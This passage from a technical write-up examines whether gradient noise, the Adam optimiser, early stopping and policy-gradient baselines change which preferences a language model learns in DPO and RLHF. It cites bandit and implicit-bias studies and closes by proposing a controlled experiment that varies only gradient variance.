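Without noise, Adam moves equally fast on weak and strong preferences because it divides out the size of the gradient. When each step uses only one vote, it moves about twice as fast on strong preferences as on weak ones. Reducing the noise could therefore help a model learn weak and rare preferences sooner relative to strong and common ones.

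The table assumes that each preference has its own parameters. If the common and rare preferences act on the same parameter, its gradient has mean 2 and variance 99, and the same denominator scales both preferences' contributions. Noise then slows the learning of both by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Preferences in a language model probably share many parameters, so the real effect should be weaker than the table suggests.

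What a model learns also depends on whether the method reduces noise evenly across preferences. When noise dominates every gradient, the model learns each preference at a rate close to $\mu/\sigma$, so cutting all the variances fourfold doubles all the rates and keeps their ratios. Noise may dominate in this way in the runs that Li and colleagues describe. To change the mix of preferences learned in this regime, a method would have to reduce the noise more for some preferences than for others.

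Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the damping matters. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compared Adam with variants that separate the damping from the sign, found that they performed very similarly, and concluded that the damping plays a secondary role. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) trained more than 1,300 language models and found a larger difference. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, closed 96% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between plain gradient descent and Adam, but Adam still matched Signum's performance with three quarters of the training budget.

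Training would still be sensitive to noise without the damping. If a gradient has mean 1 and Gaussian noise with variance 99, its sign is positive only 54% of the time, so steps that follow the sign make on average 0.08 times the progress they would make without noise. Averaging gradients before taking the sign weakens this effect, but the model still learns a noisy preference more slowly.

Adam's average step is zero wherever the mean gradient is zero, regardless of the variance. So if training can satisfy both preferences and runs long enough, it can end at the same model with high or low variance. Adam's response to noise explains different training speeds but does not by itself explain a different final model.

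### Early stopping and many solutions

Early stopping is the simpler way for training speed to affect the result. After a run as short as LLaDA 1.5's, a model that has mostly learned the common preferences and barely started on the rare ones will behave differently from a fully trained one. The difference comes from speed and would disappear with further training, but people use the version that the developer released.

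A difference can also be permanent if the objective has many solutions. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, the function used in DPO. The data can be classified perfectly, so the weights keep growing and only the ratios between them settle. On specially constructed data, Adam maximizes the classifier's margin relative to its largest weight when each batch contains every example, but relative to the square root of the sum of squared weights when each batch contains one example.

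In one dataset with four examples and four features, the second solution has weights in the ratio 1 : 0.68 : 0.58 : 0.26. The first solution gives features 1 and 2 equal weight and feature 4 at most an eighth as much. Both classify every training example correctly, but they could disagree about new ones. The one-example version visits the data in a fixed order, so this result comes from variation between examples and does not depend on random sampling. Batch size does not change the solution that plain gradient descent reaches, or the one that Signum reaches with enough momentum.

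Noise can also favour some regions of the parameter space. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, show that gradient descent with momentum $\beta_1$ and learning rate $\eta$ behaves on average as if the loss included the extra term

$$\eta\,\frac{\beta_1}{2(1-\beta_1)(1+\beta_1)}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{b},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/b$ is approximately the gradient variance with batches of $b$ examples. Training then prefers parameters at which the examples' gradients agree more closely, and larger batches weaken that preference. For Adam, the direction of the effect depends on the batch size and momentum settings. The term above is proportional to the learning rate, with a coefficient of only about $2.4\times10^{-6}$ at $\eta=10^{-6}$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, though the variance it multiplies may be large.

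### Ties between good answers

In reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, every way of dividing probability among correct answers earns the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that sampling noise breaks such ties and training then amplifies the result, because whichever correct answer the model happens to sample more often becomes more likely and is then sampled even more. In a small model with three correct outputs, GRPO started from equal probabilities and collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three.

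Lower variance would delay this collapse more than prevent it. Near a tie, the gap between two answers grows exponentially from whatever size the noise gives it. Cutting the variance 100-fold makes the initial gap ten times smaller, which delays the collapse only by the time a gap takes to grow tenfold. Which answer wins is still random. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a similar result in simulations of reinforcement learning without correct answers to check against. Larger groups reduced gradient noise but raised the amplification needed for collapse only from 2.8 to 4.0 on the paper's scale.

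Noise has less influence on which of two correct answers comes to dominate when one starts out more probable. Lochab and colleagues derive an expected change in the log-ratio of the two answers that is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so even exact gradients favour the more probable one. Sampling noise can reverse their order. Lower variance would make the outcome more predictable, and would usually favour the answer that was more probable at the start.

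These experiments had no KL penalty. Adding one would settle the choice between equally rewarded answers, because the best policy would then keep them in the same proportions as the reference model. But a run may stop before the penalty removes a preference that began as noise. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under the reference model, and the trained model has come to favour one slightly. Let $A$ be their average advantage, including the KL penalty. For a model with a separate logit for each answer, the exact gradient changes the gap between them in proportion to $A-\beta$. The gap therefore widens while $A$ is greater than $\beta$, and closes only after training has achieved most of the available improvement and $A$ has fallen below $\beta$.

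Models with similar accuracy can still have such differences. Lochab and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, which rewards an even spread over correct answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 34.1% with GRPO and 33.9% with their method. With 64 attempts at each problem, the GRPO model solved 68.4% of the problems and the other model solved 73.2%. Their method changes the objective, so this comparison isn't evidence about the effect of lower variance.

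### Equal variance and different endpoints

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) found that variance does not determine where training ends up. It used a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy strongly favored the worst arm, choosing the three with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%.

They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to account for its effect on the probabilities. Sampling arm $i$ changes that arm's logit by

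$$\alpha\,\frac{r_i-b}{\pi_i},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r_i$ the reward, $b$ the baseline and $\pi_i$ the arm's probability. If $b^*$ is the minimum-variance baseline, $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$ give equal variance and the same expected gradient at any given policy.

The policy ended at the best arm in all 15 runs with the higher baseline. With the lower baseline, it quickly committed to one arm, sometimes the one with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended at that arm, while runs with a baseline equal to the expected reward ended at the best arm.

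The difference comes from the sign of $r_i-b$. If the baseline is below 0.7, sampling the second arm makes that arm more likely, and the policy may keep choosing it without trying the best arm often enough. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the best arm's relative probability whichever arm the policy samples. Chung and colleagues prove that, for this bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse arm with positive probability, while a higher-variance baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1.

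They saw similar behaviour in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Policies trained with lower baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck. When the baseline was 1 below its minimum-variance value, the agent learned a policy that reached no goal.

### Less aggressive updates

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that the natural policy gradient with the expected reward as a baseline converges to the best arm with probability 1, given suitable step sizes. Without a baseline, it can fail to do so even when every reward is exact. The variance is unbounded in both cases because the update divides by probabilities that approach zero, so lower variance cannot explain the guarantee.

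The outcome depends on how fast the policy commits to an arm it keeps sampling. Without a baseline, the probability of choosing any other arm shrinks exponentially. If it were $e^{-t}$ at step $t$, the chance of never choosing another arm would be about 50%. With the expected reward as the baseline, the expected reward approaches the reward of the arm the policy keeps choosing, so the updates shrink as the policy commits. The probability of choosing another arm then falls no faster than about $1/t$. If it were $1/(t+1)$, the chance of never choosing another arm in $n$ steps would be $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

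Convergence can still take a long time. In one simulation with 20 arms, the policy began with an 88% probability of choosing an arm worth 0.95, while the best arm was worth 0.97. The policy took about eight million steps to move away from the worse arm. A preference-training run would normally end long before that.

### What carries over to large models

Large models usually differ from these bandits in several ways that reduce the danger. One is that ordinary policy gradients do not divide by an action's probability, so a rare response does not cause an enormous step. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient finds the better arm in a two-armed bandit, although it can stay near the worse one for a long time. In another two-armed test with a baseline of −1, the natural gradient settled on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs at three increasing step sizes.

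Small steps reduce the effect of gradient noise because their random errors average out. With steps of size $\alpha$, moving a fixed distance takes about $1/\alpha$ steps, and their independent errors add up to a displacement proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$. Steps 100 times smaller leave about a tenth of the random displacement. As the steps shrink, the path of plain gradient descent approaches the one that exact gradients would follow, unless it passes close to a point where a small error could send it toward a different solution.

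With Adam, the average path still depends on the noise however small the steps are, because the ratio $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$ does not depend on the learning rate. This makes Adam a more plausible source of lasting differences in large models than the large updates that commit the policy to a choice in the bandit experiments.

A KL penalty also discourages the policy from abandoning responses that the reference model uses. With enough training, a strong enough penalty should keep the policy from getting stuck on worse responses, as a bandit algorithm can get stuck on a worse arm. But in practice the penalty may be weak or absent, and a neural network cannot set the probability of each response independently. The bandit results prove that noise can change what a model ends up learning, but they don't show how often this happens in preference training.

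### What existing tests measure

A limited search found no experiment that changes only gradient variance and measures which preferences a language model learns. It also found no comparison of batch sizes at equal distance from the reference model and no measurements of gradient variance for different kinds of preference.

None of the closest experiments fully tests whether lower variance changes what a model learns from human preferences. The LLaDA 1.5 benchmark results are mixed and lack repeat runs for the noisier settings. The experiments on shared tool failures and on ABC used rewards for completed tasks or correct mathematics rather than human preferences.

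*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports separate scores for majority and minority groups on film reviews, with minorities of different sizes. Separate scores are useful because an average could stay the same while agreement with the minority fell and agreement with the majority rose. However, the paper compares two methods for training on diverse preferences, so any difference between them could come from their objectives. Similar measurements for runs that differ only in gradient noise would be much more informative here.

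### A decisive experiment

DPO on an ordinary language model could be used to change variance alone. Simulated annotators could vote on pairs of responses with known probabilities, based on several preferences such as brevity, politeness and caution about medical advice. At least one preference should be rare, affecting perhaps one pair in 100. One run would train on the exact probability for each pair. Another would draw a new vote from that probability each time the pair came up. Because the DPO gradient is linear in the label, both runs would have the same expected gradient at any given set of parameters.

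Further runs would use random votes for one kind of preference and exact probabilities for the rest. If noise changes the mix of preferences a model learns, the model should learn the noisy kind more slowly, and moving the noise to another kind should slow that one instead. All the runs would use the same pairs in the same order and the same number of network passes. They would not use gradient clipping, because clipping would add another nonlinear response to noise.

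The experimenters would repeat these comparisons with Adam and with plain gradient descent. They would also run Adam with denominators recorded from the run with exact probabilities. With the denominators fixed, each step would depend linearly on the current gradients. If the differences appeared with ordinary Adam but disappeared in this version, Adam's response to noise would probably be the cause.

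The main measurement would be agreement with held-out preferences of each kind, compared at equal distance from the reference model. Exact probabilities allow us to measure how far the model's predicted preference is from the target, as well as how often it chooses the right response. Each setting should have a learning rate tuned on separate data and at least ten seeds. If agreement had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, the difference between two averages of ten independent runs would have a standard error of about 0.45 points. Pairing the seeds could reduce this error.

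Training should continue well beyond the usual stopping point. If one run learns a rare preference more slowly but later catches up, noise has changed only the speed of learning. If a difference remains once the learning rate is close to zero, at equal training loss and equal distance from the reference model, the runs have found different solutions. Averaging many gradients at saved checkpoints would check that the objective stayed the same.

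A similar experiment could use RLHF. Adding independent, zero-mean noise to the baseline would raise the variance without changing the expected gradient. To test the bandit result directly, some runs could set the baseline above its minimum-variance value and others could set it below by the same amount. The gradient estimates in both groups would have equal variance at the same policy, so a consistent difference between the groups would have to come from something other than the amount of noise.
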